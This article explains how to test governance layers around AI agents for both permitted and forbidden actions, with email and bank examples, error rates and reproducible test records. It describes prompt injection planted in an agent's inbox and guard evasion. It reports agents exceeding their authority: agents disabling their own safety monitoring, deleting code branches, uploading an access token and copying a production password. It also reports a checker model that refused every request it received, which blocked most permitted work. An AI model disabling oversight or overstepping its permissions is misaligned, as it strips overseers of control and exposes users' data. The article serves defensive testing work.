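# Independent Testing of Permitted and Adversarial Behaviour in AI Agent Governance Systems

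## What is a governance feature in an AI agent, and what are its test paths?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task given in ordinary language by using tools, for example to send email, look up records, run code or call other software. A governance feature is a mechanism outside or around the model that allows, blocks, changes, escalates or records the agent's actions according to a policy. Examples include permission checks, approval steps and halt orders. These features can fail by letting a forbidden action through or by stopping work that the policy permits, so testers try them on both ordinary use and deliberate attempts to defeat them. People other than the builders may then try to reproduce the results.

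Software companies now sell such features as standard products. In October, Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* on features that assess each agent's risk and can block its changes, require human intervention or shut it down. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, find that products from Microsoft, Cisco and others share the premise that, because a model's reasoning varies from run to run, control belongs at the point of action, in a layer that works independently of the model and always gives the same answer to the same input. They add that the US agencies CISA and NSA, together with allied cybersecurity agencies, recommend checking policy at every invocation, not just at startup.

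### The agent loop and its interception points

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model, often called the host or harness, sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a proposed tool call, for example the name of an email tool with a recipient and a text. The email is not sent until the host executes the call. The host then adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model, which proposes the next step. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer.

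A governance feature can prevent an action only if it runs after the agent proposes the action and before the action is executed. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call this the prospective mode. In the retrospective mode, a feature evaluates the logs afterwards. It can raise an alarm, but it can't stop an action, such as sending an email, that has already happened.

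On 2 June 2026 Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification, an open specification, with working code, of where such checks happen and what form they take. It defines eight interception points, called "intervention points" in its documentation.

| Interception point | When the host asks for a decision |
|---|---|
| Agent startup | Before the session begins |
| Input | Once the host has assembled the user's or system's input |
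| Before a model call | Before the request reaches the model |
| After a model call | Before the host acts on the model's response |
| Before a tool call | Before the tool runs |
| After a tool call | Before the tool's result goes back to the model |
| Output | Before the final response leaves the agent |
| Agent shutdown | Before the session closes |

At each interception point, the host provides a snapshot of the current situation, which is converted under the specification into a standard input for the policy. Microsoft says this input identifies the interception point and the item under evaluation, such as the recipient and body of an email. It also contains the wider snapshot, which can include the user's role, earlier tool calls, data sensitivity and the status of any approval. If classifiers or other models have already examined the content, the input includes their findings as annotations.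 For a tool call, it includes the tool's name, clearance level and security labels.

The policy returns one of four decisions. "Allow" lets the action proceed, and "warn" does the same but records or displays a warning. "Deny" blocks the action. "Escalate" passes it to an approver, usually a person. Under the *Agent Control Specification Python SDK*, an escalated action is blocked if there is no approver or if the approval routine crashes. The version in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has a fifth decision, "transform", which lets the action proceed with altered content, such as an email with a tracking code removed.

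Designers must also decide what happens when the check itself breaks. The system can fail closed, which blocks the action, or fail open, which lets it run unchecked. Microsoft's runtime fails closed, denying the action on any internal error. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, an exercise with an email tool, the reader deliberately breaks a setting so that the runtime can no longer find the tool's name, and the runtime refuses the call. Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default wherever regulation demands governance guarantees. The drawback is that a broken check blocks permitted emails as well as forbidden ones.

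The specification covers only the decision, which the host then has to enforce. A faulty host could receive a "deny" and send the email anyway, so testing the whole mechanism requires checking both the decision and what the tool did.

### Testing an email agent

Microsoft's example for the specification is an email agent that must not send messages to external recipients. The policy runs before each tool call and denies it if the recipient is external.

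A positive test checks that the feature behaves as intended in ordinary use. For example, an employee asks the agent to send the minutes of a meeting to a colleague, and the agent proposes an email to the colleague's internal address. Before the run, the tester records that the policy should return "allow" and that the colleague should receive the minutes once, with the text unchanged.

For an adversarial test, the tester builds a path to make the feature fail. The tester plants text in a message in the agent's inbox telling the agent to forward a customer's file to an outside address, a technique known as prompt injection. The employee then asks for something harmless, such as a summary of the day's mail. The summary should arrive, and no email should leave the organisation. If the model ignores the planted text, the run counts in the agent's favour but does not test the governance feature,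 because no forbidden call reached it. A careful tester therefore also submits the forbidden call directly to the policy.

The tutorial's sample policy would fail some tests of this kind. It denies email to one named outside domain and allows everything else by default. In the tutorial's own run, a normal message goes out and the policy blocks a message to the named domain, as planned. But a message to any other outside domain would also go out. Failing closed would not prevent this, because the policy runs without error and returns allow. The sample is meant to teach the mechanics and is not a production policy, but it shows that failing closed and denying by default are separate properties. Joshi and colleagues built their prototype to deny whatever no rule explicitly permits, so it would block email to a domain that the policy writers forgot.

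Every test of the email agent ends in one of four outcomes.

| | The email goes out | The feature stops the email |
|---|---|---|
| **The requirement permits it** | Correct allow: the colleague gets the minutes | False block: the colleague gets nothing |
| **The requirement forbids it** | False allow: the outsider gets the customer's file | Correct block: the file stays inside |

The rows refer to the requirement, "no external recipients", rather than the rule as coded, because the tutorial's policy would show no errors if it were measured against its own code.

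The table also needs to cover decisions other than allow and deny. In *agt-policies*, the Python package that connects the specification to Microsoft's toolkit, an action proceeds after a warn or a transform just as it does after an allow. A forbidden email sent with a warning is therefore a false allow. After a transform, the tester has to check what the sent message contained. Escalation is harder to classify. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) counts every decision that prevents immediate, unrestricted execution as an intervention, including requests for approval. It computes separate intervention rates for actions that violate policy and actions that the system should allow. Under this convention, an internal email that waits a minute for a manager's approval is a false intervention, even though it arrives. Other testers might call it a correct allow with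 a delay. Either convention works if the tester chooses it in advance, but error rates from teams with different conventions are not comparable.

### Why the unit of testing is a path

The rule about external recipients is unusually simple because the proposed email is enough to determine whether the agent may send it. Suppose the company relaxes the rule so that the agent may write to outsiders unless it has read confidential data earlier in the session. The same email could then be permitted in one session and forbidden in another, and a test that consists of a single email can't distinguish the two cases.

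Kaptein and colleagues build their account of governance on this observation. Reading a database is harmless and so is sending an email, they point out, but one followed by the other may be a data leak. They define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, with whatever the organisation has registered about its purpose and risk class. P is the path so far, a list of completed steps, each with its type, input and output. The proposed next action, s\*, has no output yet. Σ is the organisation's shared state, for example a ledger of which agents have accessed which data. The result is the probability that s\* would violate the policy. In practice most policies return only 0 or 1.

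One of their graduated examples fits the relaxed email rule. If the proposed action sends data outside, the policy returns the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed, divided by the top level of the scale. For any other action, it returns 0. If the top level is 4, an agent that has read a level-3 record scores 0.75 when it proposes an external email, while an agent that has read only public material scores 0 for the same email.

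Several policies usually apply to the same action. Kaptein and colleagues combine each policy's probability of violation, π, into the probability that the action violates at least one policy: v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…. Two policies that each return 0.3 give 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. An organisation that blocks everything above 0.5 would block this action, although neither policy would have stopped it alone. Adding a policy can thus cause a false block on a path that previously passed its test. The formula also assumes that the policies are independent, so it counts a fact twice when two policies respond to it.

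A test path supplies each input of the function and an expected result. Its starting state fixes A and Σ, and its sequence of inputs and actions produces P and s\*. The expected result is what the feature should do. Σ is easy to overlook. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An agent on each side can stay within its own permissions while the two together pass restricted information between the sides, so a test that starts with a blank ledger cannot detect the breach.

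Microsoft's runtime, for example, keeps no memory between calls, so anything the policy needs to know about earlier steps has to be in the snapshot, which the host writes. If the host leaves out the database read, even a faultless policy will allow the leak. A tester who writes the snapshot by hand checks only the policy, so checking the host's record-keeping as well requires running the whole path. In either case, the agent's final answer is poor evidence. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes authorisation as a matter of order, in which the agent must verify before it reads or acts. The answer can look the same whichever came first, and only a trace, the time-ordered record of model calls, tool calls and policy decisions, shows the order.

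Kaptein and colleagues offer a conceptual argument without experiments, and two of them work at Kyvvu, a company that develops a policy engine of the kind they recommend. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted how often policies depend on history. They collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to their coding agents and found 1,361 policies. Only 16% depended on the order of events or the flow of data, as in "run tests before committing", but 81% of the projects had at least one such policy. Testing only single actions would therefore cover most of the policies but miss at least one in about four out of five projects. These projects are public code repositories, and a bank's rules for an email agent may divide quite differently.

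Zheng and colleagues note that an agent may write a script in one step and run it in a later one, and that the script may perform an action the agent never proposes as a tool call. A check on tool calls detects the script's launch but not what the script does. The test paths for an email agent that can also run code therefore have to include mail sent without the email tool.

### What independent reproduction can mean

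Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it does what its users need. The tutorial's policy passes verification because it correctly implements its written rule, which names one forbidden domain, but it fails validation because mail can still reach external recipients at other domains. The requirement to block external mail is also ambiguous. The tutorial's example of permitted internal mail goes to an address that begins with "customer", and many companies would call a customer external. The requirement's owner has to define "external", because no test can determine what it should mean.

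The distinction matters for independent reproduction, which can mean three different activities. One is repeating the developer's tests, which for the tutorial means sending the same three messages and comparing the results. An outside team doing this would notice if the published results depended on an undocumented setting or on the developer's machine. It would not notice the missing domains, because none of the three messages goes to one. Switching programming languages adds little. Microsoft's Python and Node examples produce the same verdict, but both load the same core and policy.

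A team may instead write its own tests from the requirement. It receives the sentence about external recipients, but not the rule or the developer's tests, and works out its own cases. It would very probably try more than one outside domain and so find the gap.

Alternatively, a group known as a red team may devise new attacks. Its members look for any way to get a message out, including ways the requirement's author never considered.

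The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to research papers whose results others have confirmed, and its definitions help to sort these activities. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* uses three terms. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own result. Reproducibility means that an independent group obtains the same result with the original researchers' artifacts, such as their software, scripts and data. Replicability means that an independent group obtains the same result with artifacts it developed entirely by itself. Older papers may use the last two terms the other way round, because ACM swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 to match usage in other sciences, as *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains.

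Repeatability has to come first, although it involves no outsider. It is not trivial with agents, because the same agent may take a different path each time it receives the same task. For this reason, Kaptein and colleagues require the policy function to be deterministic, so that an auditor who gives it the same path, proposed action and shared state gets the same score. A recorded path should therefore give the same decision on every replay, but live runs of the agent will vary. The sensible standard for live runs is the one in the first version of ACM's badge rules, which required agreement within an acceptable tolerance rather than identical results.

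Repeating the developer's tests corresponds to reproducibility. The same early rules described confirmation with the authors' own materials as a weak form of evidence, though an important first step. Writing new tests comes close to replicability, but ACM's replicators build everything themselves. Testers of a governance feature must keep the feature they are testing, so they can replace only the tests, the tools and the environment.

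ACM has no term for devising new attacks, as a red team does, because its definitions all concern getting a known result again. Once the red team finds an attack that works and records the path, the developer or another outside team can try to reproduce it like any other test.

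## Why must permitted and forbidden actions both be tested?

Permitted and forbidden actions must both be tested because a useless governance feature can get a perfect score on a test set that covers only one of them. Suppose an email agent should send meeting minutes to colleagues but never send out a customer's file, whatever an attacker plants in its inbox. A feature that blocked every action would pass every adversarial test that checks only whether the forbidden action went ahead, but the minutes would never arrive. If the feature instead allowed every action, it would pass every test of permitted actions and also let the customer's file out. Aviation software similarly has to pass tests on both normal and abnormal inputs.

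Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, defines two properties, soundness and transparency. A feature is sound if no sequence of proposed actions leads to a breach of the policy. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters an action in a sequence that complies. A useful feature needs both properties, because a feature that blocks everything is sound and one that allows everything is transparent.

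For some requirements, any check made before the action risks either allowing violations or blocking compliant sessions. Ray's example is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes the payment, the confirmation has not yet happened. If the feature allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, but blocking it would also stop sessions in which the confirmation would have come. The requirement's owner would therefore have to change the rule, for example by requiring the confirmation before the payment.

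### The two error rates

Most features make some errors of each kind, so testers need two rates:

false-allow rate = forbidden actions the feature let through ÷ all forbidden actions tested

false-block rate = permitted actions the feature stopped ÷ all permitted actions tested

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the same two fractions in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, but call the false-allow rate the miss rate. Other researchers use the terms false negatives and false positives, or attack success and over-blocking.

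Combining results for permitted and forbidden actions into one score can hide a failure to block forbidden actions, because permitted ones usually far outnumber them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and let through 17% of 52 dangerous ones. The table compares the classifier with a feature that allows every action.

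| | Errors on 10,000 ordinary actions | Errors on 52 dangerous actions | Errors on all 10,052 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier | 40 (0.4%) | 9 (17%) | 49 (0.49%) |
| Allowing everything | 0 (0%) | 52 (100%) | 52 (0.52%) |

On the combined score, both are right 99.5% of the time, although the classifier stops 43 dangerous actions and the other feature stops none.

Error rates with similar names can also have different denominators. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a "false-deny rate", the share of blocked actions that a correct policy would have permitted. Anthropic's classifier blocked about 83 actions in these two sets, 40 of them ordinary, so its false-deny rate is 48%, while its false-block rate is 0.4%. If the test set had a hundred times as many dangerous actions, the same classifier's false-deny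 rate would be about 1%.

It also matters whether false blocks are counted per action or per session. If errors were independent, a false-block rate of 0.4% per action would give a session with 100 checked actions a one-in-three chance of at least one false block.

A developer can usually lower the false-block rate by accepting a higher false-allow rate, or the reverse. The fast first stage of Anthropic's classifier, instructed to err on the side of blocking, stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first flags, cut the false-block rate to 0.4% but raised the false-allow rate to 17%. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics, to show that for any given information about an action, each false-allow rate has a lowest achievable false-block rate. Better information about the action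 can lower both rates.

Yang and colleagues found something close to the block-everything feature in a commercial product. They re-sent the requests from Claude Code to its permission checker to a stronger model. False allows on the same 24 forbidden actions fell from 10 to 1, which would have looked like a large improvement if only forbidden actions had been tested. However, the stronger model had refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and the product treats a missing answer as a block. On 224 permitted actions from other tasks, false blocks rose from 23 (10%) to 134 (60%).

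A low false-block rate can mislead in the same way. In the original runs, the checker in OpenAI's coding agent Codex blocked only 10% of permitted actions, the best result of the three products tested, but it also blocked only 7% of forbidden ones. Claude Code's checker blocked 37% of permitted actions and 46% of forbidden ones, and the checker in Alibaba's Qwen Code blocked 31% and 20%. The samples were small, but Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between how often the checker blocked permitted and forbidden actions in any of the three products.

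### Microsoft's bank-support demonstration

In August 2026 Microsoft published a worked example that used ASSERT, a testing tool, on a demonstration customer support agent for a bank. According to Microsoft, ASSERT turns a written requirement into an editable list of permissible and impermissible behaviours, generates test cases from the list, runs them against the agent and scores each failure against the policy statement behind it.

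The agent was required to have verified authorisation before reading or changing the data of any customer with a sensitive risk tier, such as "VIP". It already had a server-side check for this on deposit accounts. The check followed a fixed rule, had passed its tests and automatically covered new VIP deposit accounts. But the loan, brokerage and client-record services were added later and never called it. The check was correct wherever it ran, so testing it on more deposit accounts would not have revealed the problem. The generated cases revealed it because they also covered the other services.

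Microsoft then froze a set of 72 prompts and ran three versions of the agent on it. The baseline violated the requirement on forbidden behaviour in 8% of cases, a version with a stronger defensive prompt in 6%, and a version with a new rule in 0%. If all 72 prompts were counted, 8% is six prompts and 6% is four, so the stronger prompt may have fixed only two. None of the versions violated the requirement on permitted behaviour, so the new rule did not eliminate violations by refusing legitimate requests. Microsoft also ran a separate stress test of 72 longer conversations and kept its results separate because the denominators differed.

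The rule covers all the services because it checks the customer's risk tier, which every service reports, and not the account type. It still needs a test with a record that has no risk tier, because the published code treats such a record as "standard" and lets the data through.

Microsoft's other test covered coercion, where a user claims unverified authority and presses the agent to act on it. These requests have the same structured fields as legitimate ones, so no fixed rule could tell them apart. The baseline prompt already stated that proof of identity is not permission, and it included a keyword alarm. Microsoft compared the baseline with a hardened prompt and a classifier on 120 new frozen cases. Both new versions had a 0% violation rate on forbidden behaviour, so adversarial tests alone would have shown no difference between them. On permitted behaviour, the violation rate was 47%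 for the hardened prompt and 27% for the classifier.

The baseline also failed on 27% of legitimate requests, so the classifier removed the forbidden behaviour without a net increase in these failures. The hardened prompt increased the failure rate by 20 percentage points. The 27% includes legitimate requests that the agent itself refuses, so it is not the classifier's own false-block rate, but it is still a poor result for a bank's customers.

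The developer ran these tests itself on synthetic cases, and Microsoft presents them as an illustration of the method, not as evidence of how often agents fail in production. Even with zero violations in samples this small, the true violation rate could be above zero.

### Forbidden uses of permitted tools

The deposit-account check failed because it did not run everywhere. A check can also fail by running on every action but examining too little of each one. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, October 2026) presents tests of this weakness, built at Amazon's AWS AI Labs. It defines a tool call as violating a policy if the call uses a forbidden tool, breaks a condition on its details or circumstances, or reaches a resource outside the agent's permission. Every violating case in the test set uses a permitted tool.

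The policies belong to ten families. They limit when an operation may run, how far it may be backdated and how large an amount it may involve. They also restrict users to their own records, forbid certain tables, identifiers, regions, fields and flags, and require approval above a set amount.

Suppose a policy allows transfers of up to $500. Transfers of $400 and $600 call the same tool, so a check that reads only the tool's name must either allow both or block both. On this test set, a correct list of permitted tools would let every violation through, as would a feature that allows everything.

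Shang and colleagues' test set contains 1,374 episodes, half of them violating, from 254 simulated applications kept apart from the 698 used to generate training data. The guard is a separate language model that inspects each proposed call. An attack succeeds if at least one violating call runs before the guard blocks anything, and a benign episode counts as rejected if the system refuses or blocks any part of it. The table gives the results for the 1,070 episodes from the 187 applications that most resemble the training data.

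| Version | Attack success | Benign episodes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% | 0% |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Guard before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Guard after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Trained guard, blocking everything it flags | 3.0% | 12.5% |

The trained guard did better on both measures than an agent that had the policy in its prompt. On the 304 episodes from less familiar applications, attack success was 7.9% with the guard and 13.2% with the prompted agent, and benign rejections were 5.9% and 9.2%. Training more than halved the guard's attack success rate but doubled its benign rejections. Blocking every call that the guard only flagged for verification cut successful attacks further but stopped one in eight benign episodes.

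Even with equal numbers of violating and benign episodes, a combined score doesn't show how many errors of each kind a guard makes. On the 1,070 episodes, the trained guard and an off-the-shelf model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each made 84 errors. The trained guard let 44 attacks through and blocked 40 benign episodes, whereas Haiku let 56 attacks through and blocked 28. A bank worried about fraud could reasonably choose the trained guard, while a help desk worried about delays could reasonably choose Haiku.

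Shang and colleagues built both the guard and the tests from the same policy templates. One Claude model proposed the tool calls, supplied the guard's training labels and suggested the test labels, which a human reviewer then checked. Some of the policies are simpler than their names suggest. The "dual approval" tests check whether an approval field contains a value, not whether a second person approved. Because the study measures blocking decisions, it does not show whether the agent finished its permitted work.

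The permitted cases in a test set also need to be difficult. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard for tool calls, breaks down 307 of the guard's false positives by cause. Harmless uses of sensitive tools made up 43.6%, and a further 25.7% involved suspicious material that the agent had handled safely. Positive tests that use only innocuous tools and clean data would miss most of these errors. For the email agent, better cases would be a confidential attachment sent to a colleague who is entitled to it, and an inbox summary in which the agent ignores the planted text.

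### When ordinary instructions end in a violation

An agent can violate its rules without an attacker's involvement. Anthropic keeps a log of what it calls overeager behaviour, incidents in which its agents took more initiative than the user intended. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of code on a remote server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

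*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents overstep their authority during harmless programming tasks. Across 10,000 runs, using 20 combinations of agent and model, the agent did so 19.5% of the time. In one task, the user asked the agent only to move a database to a new structure. The agent wrote the required script but copied a live production password into it, when a reference to the stored password would have been enough. A test that checked only task completion would count this run as a success.

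Qu and colleagues deliberately favoured scenarios that triggered the behaviour and added mild pressure to the prompts or files, so the 19.5% is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in daily use. The comparison between combinations of model and host is more informative. Rates ranged from 4.8% to 57.2%, and the host, meaning the software around the model, explained 56% of the variation, against 21% for the model. A good result for a model in one host is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

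Positive tests must therefore check side effects as well as task success. For each run, Qu and colleagues judge separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it overstepped. Their checker compares the files before and after the run and flags any unrequested addition or deletion. It also searches the record of commands and tool calls, because reading a secret file doesn't change it. A positive test of the email agent would check that nobody but the colleague received the minutes, and that the agent deleted no messages and created no forwarding rules.

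The wording of a prompt can affect whether an agent exceeds its authority. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code on pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the agent was authorised to do. The agent never overstepped when the prompt included this statement, but did so 17.1% of the time when it was missing. Testing only with prompts that state the limits may therefore miss what happens when a user leaves them out.

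Yang and colleagues found the same problem in permission checkers. Of the 143 forbidden actions in their tests, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool's output, such as a rule that users may delete only their own files. The checkers had no way of knowing these rules. When Yang and colleagues added them to the requests, false-allow rates on the recorded actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false-block rates fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. The agents then repeated the tasks with the rules included and proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

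A clearer policy can reduce both errors at once, which a stricter threshold cannot do. The gain is probably a best case, because Yang and colleagues derived the added rules from the answer key and drew the forbidden actions from a single benchmark that deliberately leaves permissions vague. Real users may state their rules incompletely or wrongly.

### Are false blocks only an inconvenience?

A false block is often easier to recover from than a wrongly permitted action. A transfer to a fraudster may be impossible to recover, while a customer can usually repeat a blocked transfer the next day. Anthropic designed auto mode to limit the disruption from false blocks. When it blocks an action, it tells the agent to find a safer route, so a mistaken block usually leads to a single retry.

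The usual reason given for testing permitted actions as well as forbidden ones is that users and operators switch off controls that obstruct their work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers some evidence for this. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether.

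Frequent permission requests can also make a control less effective, even when users leave it on. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This evidence supports the reply for approval requests, but only indirectly for false blocks. Anthropic did not vary the false-block rate and measure how many users then switched the feature off. The 62% includes both clicking "don't ask again" and bypassing all checks, which is a much bigger step. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic published the figures to explain why its automated check should replace manual approval.

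False blocks can do harm even if nobody switches anything off. Some permitted actions are themselves protective, such as cancelling a fraudulent payment or revoking a stolen password, so delaying them is a safety failure. A block can also lead the agent to do something worse. In *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers compared 300 runs of a coding agent with a guard to its behaviour without one. The guard prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs, and in 100 of those it preserved all the permitted work. But 55 runs lost some permitted work, and in 7 the guard introduced abnormal behaviour that was absent without it. The guard did far more good than harm, but tests that replay recorded actions could not have revealed those 7 cases. Ray points out that once a block changes what the agent proposes next, error rates measured on fixed actions need not predict how the whole system performs.

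Blocking a permitted action and allowing a forbidden one need not carry equal weight. An organisation may accept many more false blocks on irreversible payments than on internal email, and it can set limits on both error rates for each type of action before testing begins. For approval requests, Tallam recommends a target range instead of the lowest possible number, because too few requests let serious actions through without review and too many exhaust the people who answer them.

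## How is a test written so that someone else can reproduce it?

To make a test reproducible, the tester writes down everything another person needs to set it up, run it and judge the outcome. The tester states the requirement, derives permitted and forbidden cases from it and sets the expected result for each case. The tester then freezes the versions of the model, policy and tools, runs the test in a clean environment, saves the trace and compares what happened with the expected result.

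Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating IT security, already has a detailed standard for test records. Work unit ATE_IND.2-9 of its methodology, *CEM:2022* (2022), lists eight items that a test record must contain. The record should be detailed enough for another evaluator to repeat the test and get an equivalent result. Small details such as the times in a log may differ, but the overall result should be identical.

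### From the requirement to the expected results

The email agent's requirement, "no external recipients", first needs a precise wording, such as "An email may be sent only if every recipient's address is at the company's own domain." Under this wording, customers count as external, and the rule also applies to copied recipients.

Five cases follow from it. The tester fixes the last two columns of the table before running anything.

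| Case | Recipients | Expected decision | Expected effect on the mail server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal recipient | One colleague | Allow | One message to the colleague, text unchanged |
| External recipient | One person at another company | Deny, under the recipient rule | No message |
| Mixed list | A colleague, then an outsider | Deny, under the recipient rule | No message to either |
| Malformed address | An address with nothing after the @ sign | Deny, for any reason | No message |
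| Policy service unavailable | The same colleague as in the internal case | Deny, because of an error | No message |

The requirement still doesn't specify how the feature should handle the mixed list. The feature could block the whole message, as assumed in the table, or remove the outsider and send the message to everyone else. Two teams that assumed different answers would report opposite results for the same behaviour, so the requirement's owner has to choose in advance.

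The test of the unavailable service deliberately uses an internal recipient. The policy denies external email even when the service is running, so a test with an external recipient could appear to pass without the service being down. Blocking a permitted internal email is a known drawback of failing closed. Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026) records the company's decision to accept this drawback because, if errors let actions through, an attacker who could cause errors could bypass every control. An attacker may be able to crash the policy with unexpected input, so the set also includes a malformed address.

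A feature that blocked everything would pass four of the five cases, because the correct result in those four is a denial. A fuller set would pair each forbidden case with a similar permitted one. It would pair the mixed list with a list of several colleagues and no outsider, and the malformed address with one that looks odd but is valid.

### A complete test record

The next table applies the eight items to the email agent.

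| Item required by the Common Criteria | Entry for the email agent |
|---|---|
| Behaviour to be tested | The check before each call to the email tool, with the requirement quoted in full |
| Setting up the equipment | Install the listed versions of the host, policy and email tool, and connect the tool to a test mail server that accepts every message and delivers none |
| Starting conditions | A new session, an empty mail server, and a running policy service except in the last case |
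| Stimulus | Submit the prepared email call for each case through the host |
| Observation | Save the decision, its reason and the trace, and list the server's contents after two minutes |
| Expected results and how to compare them | The five rows above: decision, recipients and text must match, and so must the reason where the table gives one, while times and message numbers may differ |
| Ending the test | Close the session, restart the policy service and empty the mail server |
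| Actual results | The decision, reason and server contents for each case, entered after the run |

The tester waits two minutes because a test that no email appears needs a time limit. Without one, a tester who checked the queue immediately could miss a message that another tester would find there a minute later.

Adversarial tests need equally thorough records. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2017), an earlier edition, requires the same kind of documentation for penetration tests, with the suspected vulnerability in place of the behaviour to be tested. Evaluators may be unable to describe in advance how they will search for vulnerabilities, because the search changes as they learn more, so the methodology requires only the attack they eventually test to be repeatable, not the search that led to it.

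Freezing the version of a hosted model means recording the most exact version identifier available, because the provider may update the model under the same name. The record also needs the model's settings and prompt. Ordinary software has a similar problem. In *The Agent's Word Is Not Enough*, a developer's account of testing code written by agents, Johnson points out that a version label such as "v4" may refer to different code next month. Johnson therefore identifies each outside component by its commit hash, an identifier that always refers to exactly one version.

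Microsoft specifies that its runtime gives the same policy decision whenever the policy configuration, the snapshot, the operating mode and the outputs of any outside components are the same. If a classifier contributes to the decision, the tester therefore has to save the classifier's output too.

A clean environment contains nothing from earlier work. A test that depends on a file or setting that exists only on the developer's machine will fail in a clean environment, so the developer can correct the instructions before an outsider runs into the problem. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators who have to install a product must similarly follow only the guidance supplied with it.

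The standard logs may not be enough for the trace. By default, Microsoft's runtime records decisions, reason codes and durations, but omits prompts, tool arguments and model output to protect private data. Such a log would show that the policy denied something, but not the email's recipient. A test with invented data has no privacy to protect, so the tester can also save the full snapshots.

### Passing for the wrong reason

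A test that runs a live agent with planted text in the inbox can pass merely because the model did not act on the text. If the company later switches to a model that is more likely to act on such text, the customer's file will depend on a feature this test never exercised.

One remedy is to submit the forbidden action directly to the feature, as Microsoft does in its email example. A few lines of code submit an email call with an external recipient to the policy check and assert that the result is "deny".

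If the test checked only the decision, it would pass even with a broken policy, because the runtime also returns "deny" after an internal error. A misspelt setting that disabled the recipient rule could then look like a success. The expected results above therefore include a reason as well as a decision, since Microsoft reserves separate reason codes for runtime errors. The internal case is a further safeguard, because a broken policy would also block the email to the colleague.

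The test record specifies sending each prepared call through the host and then checking the mail server, because calling the policy check directly does not show whether the host enforces the decision. Microsoft's specification also has a "test" policy type that returns fixed answers. A tester could set it to deny everything, have the host attempt an ordinary internal email, and check that no message reaches the server. If one does, the fault lies in the host, because the policy was set to deny it.

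The other remedy is to repeat the test with the feature switched off. The forbidden email should now reach the test server. If it doesn't, something other than the feature stopped it, and the earlier pass is not evidence that the feature works. In the malformed case, the mail server itself may have blocked the email, because many servers reject such addresses. The record therefore specifies a server that accepts everything. The server must also be isolated and the customer's file invented, because the attack is meant to succeed in this run.

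With a live model, the switched-off run also shows how many of the failed attacks the feature itself stopped. Suppose that 20 of 100 attacks succeed with the feature off and 1 succeeds with it on. The feature stopped about 19 of the 20 attacks that got past the model, or 95%. The overall failure rate of 99% overstates its effect, because about 80 attacks would have failed without it. If only one or two attacks had succeeded with the feature off, the test would provide almost no evidence about the feature. In the tests by Shang and colleagues, 98.5% of attacks succeeded when the agent ran without the policy, so nearly every case could test the guard. Live runs vary, so a single pair can mislead, and the tester has to repeat both versions.

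### Planting faults to test the tests

Switching the feature off is a crude form of mutation testing, an established software engineering technique. Programmers plant small faults in a program, one at a time, and run the tests on each faulty version. If every test still passes, the tests cannot detect that fault.

The same can be done with the email policy.

| Planted fault | Case that should now fail |
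|---|---|
| The feature is off | External recipient |
| The policy blocks only one named outside domain | External recipient, if the address is at a different domain |
| The policy reads only the first recipient | Mixed list, if the colleague comes first |
| An error leads to "allow" | Policy service unavailable |
| The policy blocks everything | Internal recipient |

As the conditions in the table show, a test can easily miss the fault it is meant to catch. If the outsider came first in the mixed list, a policy that checked only the first recipient would deny the email and pass the test. The second fault is the one in Microsoft's tutorial policy. An outside team can plant such faults without knowing how the developer chose the tests, and each fault the tests miss indicates a case the developer should add.

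Some planted faults do not affect behaviour, such as a change to a rule that another rule already covers. No test can detect these, so someone has to examine the faults the tests missed before concluding that the tests are weak.

### Assuming that the agent is already compromised

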